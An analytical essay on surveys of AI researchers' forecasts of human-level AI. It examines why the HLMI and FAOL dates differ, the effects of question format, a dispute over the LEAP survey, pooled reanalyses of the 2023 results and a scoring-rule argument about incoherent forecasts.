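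I suspect that the HLMI group thought too little about the hardest kinds of work, and that the FAOL group thought about them almost exclusively after answering several questions about jobs. This would explain why the dates for the surgeon and the AI researcher fall after the HLMI date, why the FAOL date follows that of the last occupation so closely, and why listing jobs has an effect in the direction that support theory predicts. It would also mean that the field's true opinion, if there is one, lies somewhere between the HLMI and FAOL dates. But the survey can't confirm this, because the two groups were given different definitions, assumptions about science and preceding questions.

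### An experiment that would decide

A better design would vary these three things separately. Some respondents would get the HLMI definition and others the FAOL definition. In each group, half would read the assumption about undisrupted science and half would not. Half would first give dates for the four jobs and name a last one, and the other half would go straight to the main question. That makes eight versions, which the software could assign at random.

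If the job questions cause the gap, removing them should bring the FAOL date close to the HLMI date, and asking them before the HLMI question should make the HLMI date decades later. If the assumption about science matters, giving it to the FAOL group should make that group's dates earlier. If the gap remains after both changes, the cause must be how people understand "every task" and "all occupations".

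AI Impacts could do this with a survey the same size as its last analysis in 2023, which covered 2,488 answers to the two questions, or 311 for each of eight versions. Even if opinions were as divided as possible, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 4 percentage points. The gap for 2047 is more than 30 points, so a change that removed even a third of it would probably show up.

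After the main question, each respondent would also answer the other one, and then date the AI researcher's job if they hadn't already. The software would show all the answers together, with a note that HLMI seems to imply the others, and respondents could change an answer or explain why they stand by it. Respondents who say that choosing a research question isn't a task, or that they expect a war, have two consistent opinions. Those who change an answer have made an error, and we could see which published date is further from their considered view by whether they move HLMI later or the jobs earlier. Finally, the survey could ask when they expect machines to have actually replaced people in these jobs. If someone then moves the feasibility date earlier so that it comes before the replacement date, their original answer was about adoption.

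## The same event asked in different formats

The HLMI and FAOL groups read different definitions, assumptions and preceding questions, so the gap between their dates doesn't isolate the effect of format. AI Impacts also ran a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning each respondent one of two formats for all the timing questions. Respondents gave either years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) or probabilities for given years (the fixed-years format). The milestone and its definition were the same in both.

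### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format, according to Grace and colleagues. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-probabilities format alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years format alone would have given 2057. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

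Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers in both formats. Suppose a researcher thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years. She should say "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years, and "in 20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%. The median raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, don't match.

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Longest period |
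|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

People asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely answered 20. People asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years said 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The 10% mark also comes later in this fixed-years format, at 10 years rather than 5. For FAOL, the formats can be compared directly only at 10%, where they differ proportionally less (40 years and 50).

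FAOL comes much later than HLMI in both halves of the table, so the question format can't explain the gap between them. But the effects of changing the event and changing the format are fairly close in size. Among people who supplied years, the median wait for FAOL is 3.5 times the wait for HLMI. Changing the format doubles the HLMI wait, even though the event is the same.

Adamczewski illustrates the format effect with a more ordinary milestone, the automation of the retail salesperson's job. He compares one prediction, a 50% chance by 2043, with the answers in each format. Among people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was the 85th percentile, so at most 15% of them gave a later year. Among people asked for the probability by 2043, the median answer was 50%.

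Many people in both groups gave exactly this round-numbered answer, so the two percentiles are a little hard to compare. Another of Adamczewski's figures avoids this problem. The middle half of the answers about 2043 ran from 30% to 90%, so at least a quarter of that group gave 30% or less. Anyone who gives 30% or less for 2043 must put the 50% date after 2043. So at least 25% of one random group had a 50% date after 2043, compared with at most 15% of the other.

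Answers also differ between formats for later dates. The median chance given for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the people who were asked for a year and gave one for the 90% mark chose a year before 2073.

The format effect for HLMI may arise partly because the fixed-years format makes doubt easier to express. A person who thinks HLMI may never arrive can enter a low probability for every period, whereas in the other format respondents are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, which presumes that it will. This explanation doesn't work well for the question about retail salespeople, where the format effect is also large, because more than a quarter of the respondents asked about 2073 gave a probability of 100%.

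The effect also appears outside AI Impacts' surveys. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed the forecasts of 296 machine-learning researchers from a survey that began in late 2019. They asked most respondents when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format produced waits 57% shorter than the fixed-years format, a slightly larger reduction than the halving for HLMI in 2023. In a model that included only respondents' backgrounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America. Once the model also included features of the survey, the format was the only statistically significant predictor.

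### A share of panelists reported as a chance

In November 2025, a dispute about another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), renewed discussion of the ESPAI results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, which regularly collects predictions from AI experts and from forecasters with good records. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

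The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute's report and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum presented these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario.

On the same forum, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning. The writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 49 of 57 panelists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 13 of them to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should predict is

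0.23 × 49/57 + 0.77 × 13/57 ≈ 37%

or about 21 people. (titotal's post has 20 people and 35%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) This average is the best answer because the institute scores the forecasts by their squared error.

If a panelist with these expectations about her colleagues answered 23%, she would have to believe that rapid progress had almost no chance, since 13 of 57 is already 23%. If she instead expected every panelist to judge correctly, her 23% would be the probability she gave to rapid progress. The published average fits both beliefs, so we can't distinguish them from the answers to this question.

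The respondents may not have done any such calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted on the forum that he had misread it as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. A footnote in the institute's report described the question in much the same way. Some panelists may well have simply given the probability of rapid progress, in which case the original summary happened to be accurate for them.

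Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, first defended the use of probabilities but agreed to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three. By 2 December the institute had gone further and rewritten the passages to say that the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the old version had already spread, and that month a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) presented the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario.

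The institute asked the odd question because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast of it, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal accepts this and proposes asking for the plain probability as well. Questions about a public benchmark avoid the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a later wave, the median expert gave AI an even chance by 2030 of succeeding at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

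The mistake affected one question of 18, and titotal doesn't think it invalidates the rest of the report. The LEAP report presented the panel's answers as responses to a question the panel was never asked. The institute could fix that by rewriting a few sentences, but rewriting would not reconcile ESPAI's figures of 17 and 34 years.

Bouchard objected mainly to the scenarios themselves. She thought the slow one already described something close to human-level AI, which left no suitable option for a sceptic who expected hardly any progress and might lead everyone else to treat it as a minimum. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that a sceptic could still choose "slow" as the best match. He added that panelists had given that scenario only 28%, which suggested that most of them didn't find it wildly ambitious.

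Bouchard answered with the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, she argued, nothing in the answers would have revealed that a question about occupations would produce a date 69 years later. A wording effect shows up only when someone also asks the question in a different form. She also pointed out that Tereick could equally have cited a high figure for the slow scenario as proof that respondents had seen past the wording, so the figure is no evidence of whether there was a wording effect.

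Bouchard is right about the logic, but she chose a weak example. Murphy replied that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations, and anyone who thinks the two differ can accept the 69-year gap without conceding that the wording caused it. The two formats of the HLMI question would have been a better comparison, despite the smaller gap between them, because they ask about the same event.

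### Whether there is an opinion to measure

If format alone can double the predicted wait, researchers may have no date in mind until someone asks for one. On this view, a respondent who reads "50%" and one who reads "20 years" each start from the number they are given and make up an answer that seems reasonable. The survey would then measure how people respond to the questionnaire, and averaging the two formats would not fix that. Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the responses, even the aggregate answers are probably not an accurate guide.

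Critics could also cite the 2019 survey, whose newly recruited respondents gave their milestone an even chance by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method of analysis to the 2016 answers, they got 2058 for HLMI, and they took the small difference as a sign that expert opinion was stable. But the 2019 milestone, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, should be much easier to reach than HLMI, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. If the date hardly moves when the milestone becomes easier, but moves by 17 years when only the format changes, it seems to have little to do with the milestone.

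Researchers may have come to expect slower progress in the meantime, which would have cancelled out the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and asked them again using the original HLMI definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits this explanation, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

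The largest format effect comes from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study that Bouchard and Grace both discuss. When members of the public stated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When they saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. After looking into this case and LEAP, Bouchard began to doubt whether she should keep citing ESPAI at all.

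Katja Grace had answered this kind of criticism two weeks before Bouchard's post, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She writes that the team varied the wording on purpose. The early surveys showed that wording mattered, so the later ones kept all the versions and reported the differences. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses AI Impacts of hiding the problem, and it makes ESPAI better than a survey that asks its question in only one way. But it doesn't answer the argument that there is no opinion to measure, and the reported differences are the main evidence for that argument. Combining the formats doesn't reveal the right date either, because the 2047 figure depends on giving each format to half of the respondents.

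Her second reply is that rough guesses can still be informative. Policymakers have to act on some guess about the future. Many people also once assumed that nobody who worked in AI worried about existential risk, and a survey can refute that without producing a precise number. Similarly, either format would correct someone who thought AI researchers regarded HLMI as centuries away. But the dates would be very little help in choosing between a plan for 2040 and a plan for 2057, because each format supports a different plan. Grace lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and would often rather people respond with more dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers.

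She also points out that differently worded questions about extinction got similar answers. Everyone estimated the chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Each person then answered one of three versions of a more direct question, about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. One version set no time limit, another covered only the next 100 years, and the third covered only cases in which people fail to control AI. In 2023 the medians were 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the one about control. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics complain that the framing of the extinction questions skews the result. The similar medians count against one loaded phrase having produced the 5%.

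They are weak evidence against the format problem because all four questions asked for a percentage. AI Impacts varied what the percentage was about, whereas the comparison between fixed years and fixed probabilities varied the form of the answer. Respondents would also produce a constant 5% if they wrote "5%" for any disaster that seemed unlikely but possible. And the narrower question about control got the highest median, so respondents weren't paying close attention to what each version included.

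Discussing the lay study with the lightning example, Grace argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. But the lay respondents seem to have made roughly that jump. Her better evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If careful thought lowered estimates by a factor of thousands, theirs should have been much lower.

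Respondents' answers within a single format show that they have some opinion. In 2023 the median chance within 20 years was 50% for automating retail sales, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the format alone determined the answers, the three should have been about the same. Respondents who gave years also differed from one another by more than the formats do. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 7 years at the 15th percentile and 50 years at the 85th. The researchers seem to have a vague sense that some things will come sooner than others and that HLMI is some decades away. When they have to give a number, the format strongly influences which one they choose.

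Mathers reached a similar view after the argument over LEAP. He had told Bouchard that the survey should change her mind, but he largely withdrew this claim. He still doubted that expert surveys have "zero value", and he couldn't see a better way to find out what experts think.

### Movement under constant wording

Defenders of the surveys can also argue that a change in the dates from one survey to the next should reflect a change in opinion. Even if each date depends on the wording, the wording stays almost the same between surveys, so its effect on the dates should too.

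For this to work, the distortion has to stay the same. Suppose the wording multiplies the wait that respondents would otherwise give, W, by a constant k. Between two surveys the constant cancels:

kW₂ / kW₁ = W₂ / W₁

The proportional change in the wait is then correct, even though both waits are wrong. The waits for HLMI and FAOL should change by the same proportion as long as opinion about the two moves together, even if the two questions have different constants.

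If respondents had no opinion and reacted only to the form, their waits would stay the same, because the form is worded in years from now, and each date would move later by exactly the time between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, HLMI would have moved from 2060 to 2061 and FAOL from 2164 to 2165. The actual 2023 dates were 2047 and 2116. The HLMI wait fell by 37% and the FAOL wait by 35%, similar declines for two questions whose dates lie seven decades apart. The fixed-years format alone gave an HLMI date of 2057 in 2023, which is still earlier than the 2060 that the two formats combined gave in 2022. By the 2024 survey, the HLMI wait had fallen by another 25% and the FAOL wait by another 20%.

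Expected dates for narrower milestones also moved earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date was one year earlier. All this is good evidence that researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT arrived, but weaker evidence about AI itself, since they could have overreacted to the news.

The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is much less favourable to the defenders. Over those six years the HLMI date barely moved, so the wait for HLMI fell by 16%, while the FAOL date moved later and the wait for FAOL grew by 18%. A constant distortion could produce this only if opinion about all tasks and opinion about all occupations really moved in opposite directions, and it is hard to see why they would have.

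The later FAOL date could be due to chance, since the 2016 sample was small, but most of the individual tasks and three of the four occupations also moved later over the period, as did the HLMI forecasts of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched. The HLMI date may therefore be the misleading one, and researchers may have become somewhat more pessimistic without that date reflecting it. A reader who had seen only the HLMI results in 2022 would have concluded that opinion was stable or slightly more optimistic, while one who had seen only the FAOL results would have concluded that it had become more pessimistic.

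A change in a median can also exaggerate how far opinion has moved. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. However, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% across the three direct versions of the question rose only from about 47% to 51%. Many people choose either 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share at 10% or above passes one half.

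Constant wording therefore makes the surveys more useful for tracking opinion than for dating HLMI, provided that the answers to several questions shift together. They did between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast time to both milestones fell by about a third. A proportion describes this change better than a number of years, because one date moved 13 years earlier and the other 48.

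## Pooling the two answers into one forecast

Keeping the wording of survey questions constant makes it easier to track changes in opinion, but AI Impacts' results still give two different dates for human-level AI. In December 2024, Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers to both questions into a pooled forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. That is 26 years after the published HLMI date of 2047 and 43 years before the published FAOL date of 2116.

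### How the pool is built

He first replaces the gamma curve that AI Impacts had fitted to each person's three points. In one of his examples, a respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve had already passed 99.9% by then. That turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. The fitting program let this happen because, with squared errors, a miss from 90% to nearly 100% counted the same as a miss from 50% to 60%. The respondents had only typed numbers into boxes and never saw a curve, and Adamczewski thinks a curve drawn on their behalf should at least pass through those numbers. His own curves do. (The software that draws them is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves and the rest of his code.)

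He can't pool the raw answers without first fitting curves, because the two formats and the different final years in the HLMI and FAOL questions leave no common set of points to combine.

Next he gives the two questions equal weight. HLMI would otherwise supply 69% of the pooled answers, so he draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers, allowing repeats, until the two balance. Each FAOL answer then counts about 2.2 times as much as an HLMI answer, but the extra draws add no information about FAOL.

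In the last step he takes the median of the pooled curves instead of the mean. For each year he ranks all the individual probabilities and keeps the middle one. He could equally have ranked, for each probability, the years in which the individual curves reach it, and kept the middle year. He suspects that the two procedures always agree but says he hasn't written down a proof. The argument is short. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives for year t, and Tᵢ(p) is the year in which that curve reaches probability p, then

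median of Fᵢ(t) ≥ p ⇔ at least half the curves have reached p by year t ⇔ median of Tᵢ(p) ≤ t

(With an even number of curves there are two middle values, and the procedures can differ slightly.) The mean has no such property.

The table shows the pooled forecast beside the two that Adamczewski computed by the original method.

| Forecast | Combined by | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
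| HLMI | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, and Adamczewski quotes that date in his text, but his table has 2110, which he doesn't explain. It may be a copying error, since 2110 is also the 80% date for HLMI in the row above. It may also come from his new code, since the FAOL curve is so flat that a difference of about three percentage points moves the date by six years. Nothing below depends on which figure is right.

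The pooled 80% date is stranger, because it is earlier than the 80% dates of both pooled forecasts. Averaging two curves cannot produce that result, so it must come from using the median.

### What the median changes

Suppose three people give a milestone probabilities of 1%, 2% and 60% for some early year. The mean is 21% and the median is 2%. For a much later year they give 30%, 98% and 99%, so the mean is 76% and the median is 98%. In each case the outlying answer pulls the mean toward it, but the median would be the same if that answer were closer to the other two. As a result, the median curve starts lower than the mean curve, rises more steeply and ends higher.

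Adamczewski found this pattern in all six milestones he plotted: HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations. It is most extreme for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability and a minority give it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. A majority is almost certain that FAOL will have happened by 2500, while a sizeable minority doubts it. Opinion on HLMI is also lopsided, but never splits so sharply.

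The mean and the median both summarise two clusters of answers poorly. The mean gives a probability that hardly anyone holds. The median falls in the larger cluster, so if the clusters are nearly equal in size, a few people changing their answers can move it from one cluster to the other.

To see how much of the change comes from pooling, we can work out roughly what the pool would have looked like with the mean. When both questions have equal weight, the pooled mean is halfway between the two original curves:

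F(t) = [F_HLMI(t) + F_FAOL(t)] / 2

In 2037 the FAOL curve is at 10%. The HLMI curve is at about 31%, if we assume that it rises evenly between 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. The pooled mean is then just over 20%, so its 20% date is about 2036. Pooling therefore moves the 20% date by about 5 years, from 2031 to 2036, and switching to the median moves it by another 12, from 2036 to 2048. (Making the two changes in the opposite order might divide the 17 years differently.)

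Pooling accounts for nearly all of the change in the 50% date. By the same kind of estimate, the pooled mean reaches 50% some time in the 2070s, close to the pooled median's 2073. Adamczewski also notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each question separately.

The choice between the median and the mean matters again at 80%. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at about 50%, so their average is about 65%. The pooled mean must reach 80% after 2110, possibly centuries after, whereas the pooled median reaches it in 2103.

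The early end of the forecast matters most to anyone making plans now. A 20% chance of full automation within 13 years calls for different preparations from a 20% chance within 25, and which figure the forecast gives depends mostly on how the analyst combines the curves. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He says he prefers the median only because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities. He has "moderate" confidence in pooling HLMI with FAOL. He has high confidence in his new curves, which barely change the result, and very high confidence in showing how widely the respondents differ, which doesn't change the dates at all.

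He did look for a better rule. A well-known candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the root and converts the result back to a probability. It is sensitive to very small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric rule gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric rule gives 1.0%. The rule fails on the ESPAI data because, for almost any year, some curves are at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value pulls the result to 0% or 100%.

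Capping extreme probabilities can make the rule usable, for example by treating anything below 10% as 10% and anything above 90% as 90%. With those caps, it gives roughly the same curves as the arithmetic mean. So by using the mean, AI Impacts in effect ignores whether a respondent thinks an event has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. Adamczewski finds this odd because the survey explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% years. But the result depends heavily on the choice of cap, and nothing in the data settles that choice, so he doesn't recommend the capped rule for a headline forecast either.

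He has doubts about the median, but the summary he recommends depends on it. He asks readers not to reduce the survey to the year of a 50% chance, and suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. Two dates convey more uncertainty than one, but both of these depend on using the median, while the 50% date he leaves out would be about the same either way. A reader who accepts pooling but keeps the mean would have to replace 2048 with 2036.

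The summary also makes the forecast look more certain than the answers behind it. The original 50% dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, both lie outside the range from 2048 to 2103. This can happen because the pooled median reaches 80% once half of all the curves do. Most of that half can come from the HLMI group while many FAOL respondents are still near zero.

The shaded band that Adamczewski draws around the curve corrects this impression. It covers the middle half of respondents, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. For 2048 the band runs from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. He acknowledges that part of that width comes from disagreement between people and part from the wording of the questions.

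### Should there be one forecast at all?

Adamczewski argues for pooling mainly on the practical ground that most people will remember only one number from a survey, however many the researchers publish. If AI Impacts doesn't choose that number, readers will, and they can pick whichever date suits what they already believed. His count of citations suggests that they mostly pick the HLMI date. AI Impacts hoped that presenting the two results separately would encourage nuance, but he thinks the effort is largely futile.

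He also argues that opponents of pooling are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats "with equal weight", so if different answers to different wordings must be kept separate, AI Impacts should split the 2047 date by format as well. He is right that some pooling is unavoidable. But the two formats are designed to elicit forecasts of the same event, while HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if jobs consist of tasks, so someone can accept the first kind of pooling and reject the second.

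If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the pooled forecast doesn't predict either one. Taken literally, Adamczewski's phrase "all tasks or occupations" means that at least one of the two milestones has arrived, which must be at least as likely as HLMI alone. But HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while the pool gives "all tasks or occupations" only 20% by 2048. The phrase makes sense only if "or" means "whichever of the two the respondent was asked about", which isn't an event anyone needs to plan for.

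Averaging the two answers can be sensible even if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, in which case the answers can't both be right. Someone who reads 60 kg on one bathroom scale and 70 kg on another knows that at least one is wrong, but 65 kg is a sensible guess until she learns which scale is broken. The case for equal weights therefore depends on not knowing which question misleads people more. A reader who thinks that listing difficult jobs made the FAOL date too late should give HLMI more than half the weight, and one who thinks that the HLMI group forgot the difficult jobs should give it less than half.

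Equal weighting also depends on which questions AI Impacts happened to ask. Had it described human-level machines in a third way and given that version to a third group, the same principle would have cut the weight of HLMI from a half to a third, though nothing about HLMI would have changed. (One could instead adjust the two probabilities until they respect the required order, but that method has its own literature.)

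Adamczewski grants that expert opinion may be undefined, but considers this a rather philosophical point. He says that in practice the answers can either be combined or left apart, and that a usable result requires combining them, as long as the separate results stay available. This is a fair answer to someone who needs a number for a model. But the combined answers would have a median even if the researchers' opinions were undefined, so the median may not describe anything they believe.

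Reporting a single headline forecast doesn't prevent selective use either. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the pooled forecast at length and then offers people with short timelines a $10,000 bet on whether superintelligent AI will arrive by the end of 2028. The post uses the pooled result as evidence for one side of the timelines debate, much as the HLMI date is used elsewhere.

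AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis but did not adopt the pool. Its short blog post *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits the reanalysis with "several improvements over the earlier analysis", and Adamczewski reports that the organisation plans to use his code for later surveys. But the October 2025 journal paper still uses gamma curves, takes their mean and reports HLMI and FAOL separately. Portfolio's account of the latest survey also gives separate dates.

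### A rough estimate of the wording error

The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how much any one wording might mislead respondents, and so how much weight to give an answer. The following model is only an illustration, and neither AI Impacts nor Adamczewski uses it.

Treat HLMI and FAOL as two attempts to measure the same wait. Since the answers have tended to move in proportion, it is natural to work with logarithms, so that doubling a wait and halving it are errors of equal size. Let θ be the logarithm of the true wait and yⱼ the logarithm of the wait reported under wording j. Then

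yⱼ = θ + eⱼ

where eⱼ is an error that the wording introduces. Assume that these errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of σ.

In 2023 the waits were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.18 and 4.53, and they differ by 1.35. The difference between two independent errors has a typical size of σ√2, so

σ ≈ 1.35 / √2 ≈ 0.96

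An error of 0.96 on this scale means that a single wording would typically give a wait that is too long or too short by a factor of about 2.6. The waits in the 2024 survey, 18 and 74 years, give a similar error of about 1.0.

How much a reader should learn from such an answer depends on how unsure she was beforehand. Let τ be the standard deviation of her own estimate, again in logarithms. After she has seen k wordings, the best combined estimate gives the average survey answer a weight of

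τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

and her earlier estimate gets the rest. With a prior spread of 1.0, one wording gets about 52% of the weight and the average of both gets about 69%. The table shows what different spreads mean for a reader whose own best guess is 30 years.

| Prior spread τ | Range she thinks about two-thirds likely | Weight of one wording | Weight of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 to 49 years | 21% | 35% |
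| 1.0 | 11 to 82 years | 52% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 4 to 222 years | 81% | 90% |

In the middle row, hearing only about HLMI moves this reader's estimate from 30 years to about 27, and hearing only about FAOL moves it to about 54. Hearing about both moves it to about 41, or 2064 counted from the survey, and shrinks the range she thinks two-thirds likely to between 23 and 72 years. She learns something from the contradictory answers, but much less than the narrow band around AI Impacts' published curves might suggest.

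The average wait in this calculation is 47 years, the square root of 24 × 93. That gives 2070, close to Adamczewski's 2073. His pool and this model therefore have similar midpoints, but they treat the gap between the questions differently. In the pool, the gap adds to the spread among the curves, and taking the median partly removes it. In the model, the gap determines how far to trust the result.

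Recruiting more respondents would barely help, because it reduces only sampling error, which is already tiny compared with wording error. For the 2023 FAOL date, sampling error is at most about four years in a forecast of 93 years, or 0.04 on the logarithmic scale, while wording error is 0.96. Removing sampling error would raise the weight of the FAOL answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Asking the question in more wordings would help a good deal. If their errors are independent, four wordings would together get 81% of the weight with a prior spread of 1.0, and ten would get 92%.

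The estimate of 0.96 is very uncertain because it comes from a single difference. Even if the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.43 to about 31. At the lower end, the average of the two answers would get 92% of the weight, and at the upper end almost none. The data from these two questions don't rule out the upper end, but common sense does, since it would mean that small changes of wording routinely turn decades into billions of years. The two formats of the HLMI question, with waits of 17 and 34 years, imply a smaller error of about 0.49, or a factor of 1.6.

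Another assumption of the model is that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If automating all jobs really will take longer than automating all tasks, part of the gap is a real difference, and the wording error is smaller than 0.96. If HLMI implies FAOL but FAOL might come first, any real difference would put FAOL earlier, so the wording error must be larger than 0.96 to produce the gap.

It is also doubtful that the two groups' errors are independent. If the HLMI group neglected the hardest work and the FAOL group focused on it, the HLMI wait is too short and the FAOL wait is too long. These errors would largely cancel in the average, so the average deserves more weight than the model gives it.

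Pooling the two answers does not cancel errors they share, and the gap between them does not measure those errors. The two groups came from the same conferences, answered in the same month of 2023 and had just lived through the same year of AI news. If that year made everyone too optimistic, or if researchers generally misjudge how long their field will take, both waits are wrong in the same direction. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the model cuts the weight of the two answers from 69% to 41%. The weight could then never exceed 50%, however many wordings the survey used. AI Impacts could estimate the wording error by asking more versions of the question, but estimating the shared error requires comparing forecasts with what later happened.

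## Whether incoherent forecasts are less accurate

If HLMI implies FAOL, we already know that the average HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023 contain some error. We can work out another pair of forecasts today that will be more accurate, taken together, whatever happens by 2043.

### A pair of forecasts that must do better

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the scores for several events are added together.

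The squaring matters because it gives forecasters a reason to be honest. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event is 60% likely. If she says 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 65%, it rises to 0.2425. Without the squaring, she would do better to exaggerate, because saying 65% would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. A scoring rule is proper if people always expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

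Bruno de Finetti showed in 1974 that, under squared error, any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better however events turn out. Predd and colleagues proved this for every continuous proper scoring rule, and showed that a coherent set has no such alternative. Their proof assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that need not be sums of this kind.

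Adamczewski reports that in the 2023 fixed-years format, the mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL, there are only three possible outcomes by 2043: neither milestone, FAOL alone, or both. On a graph with HLMI on the horizontal axis and FAOL on the vertical axis, these outcomes are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A pair of forecasts is coherent exactly when it lies inside the triangle formed by these points or on its edge.

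The survey's pair, (0.347, 0.123), lies outside the triangle, below the sloping edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The nearest point on that edge is (0.235, 0.235), which replaces both answers with their average. Moving the forecast there brings it closer to all three corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that matches the actual outcome, so the move improves the score whatever the outcome.

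| Outcome by 2043 | Score of the survey's answers | Score of 23.5% for both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.136 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| FAOL only | 0.890 | 0.640 | 0.249 |
| Both | 1.196 | 1.170 | 0.025 |

(The improvements are calculated from unrounded scores.) If the HLMI answer exceeds the FAOL answer by d, the improvement is d²/2 if both milestones arrive or neither does, and d + d²/2 if only FAOL does. Here d is 0.224, so the improvement is at least 0.025. That is 19% of the survey's score if neither milestone arrives and 2% if both do. If d were half as large, the minimum improvement would be a quarter as large.

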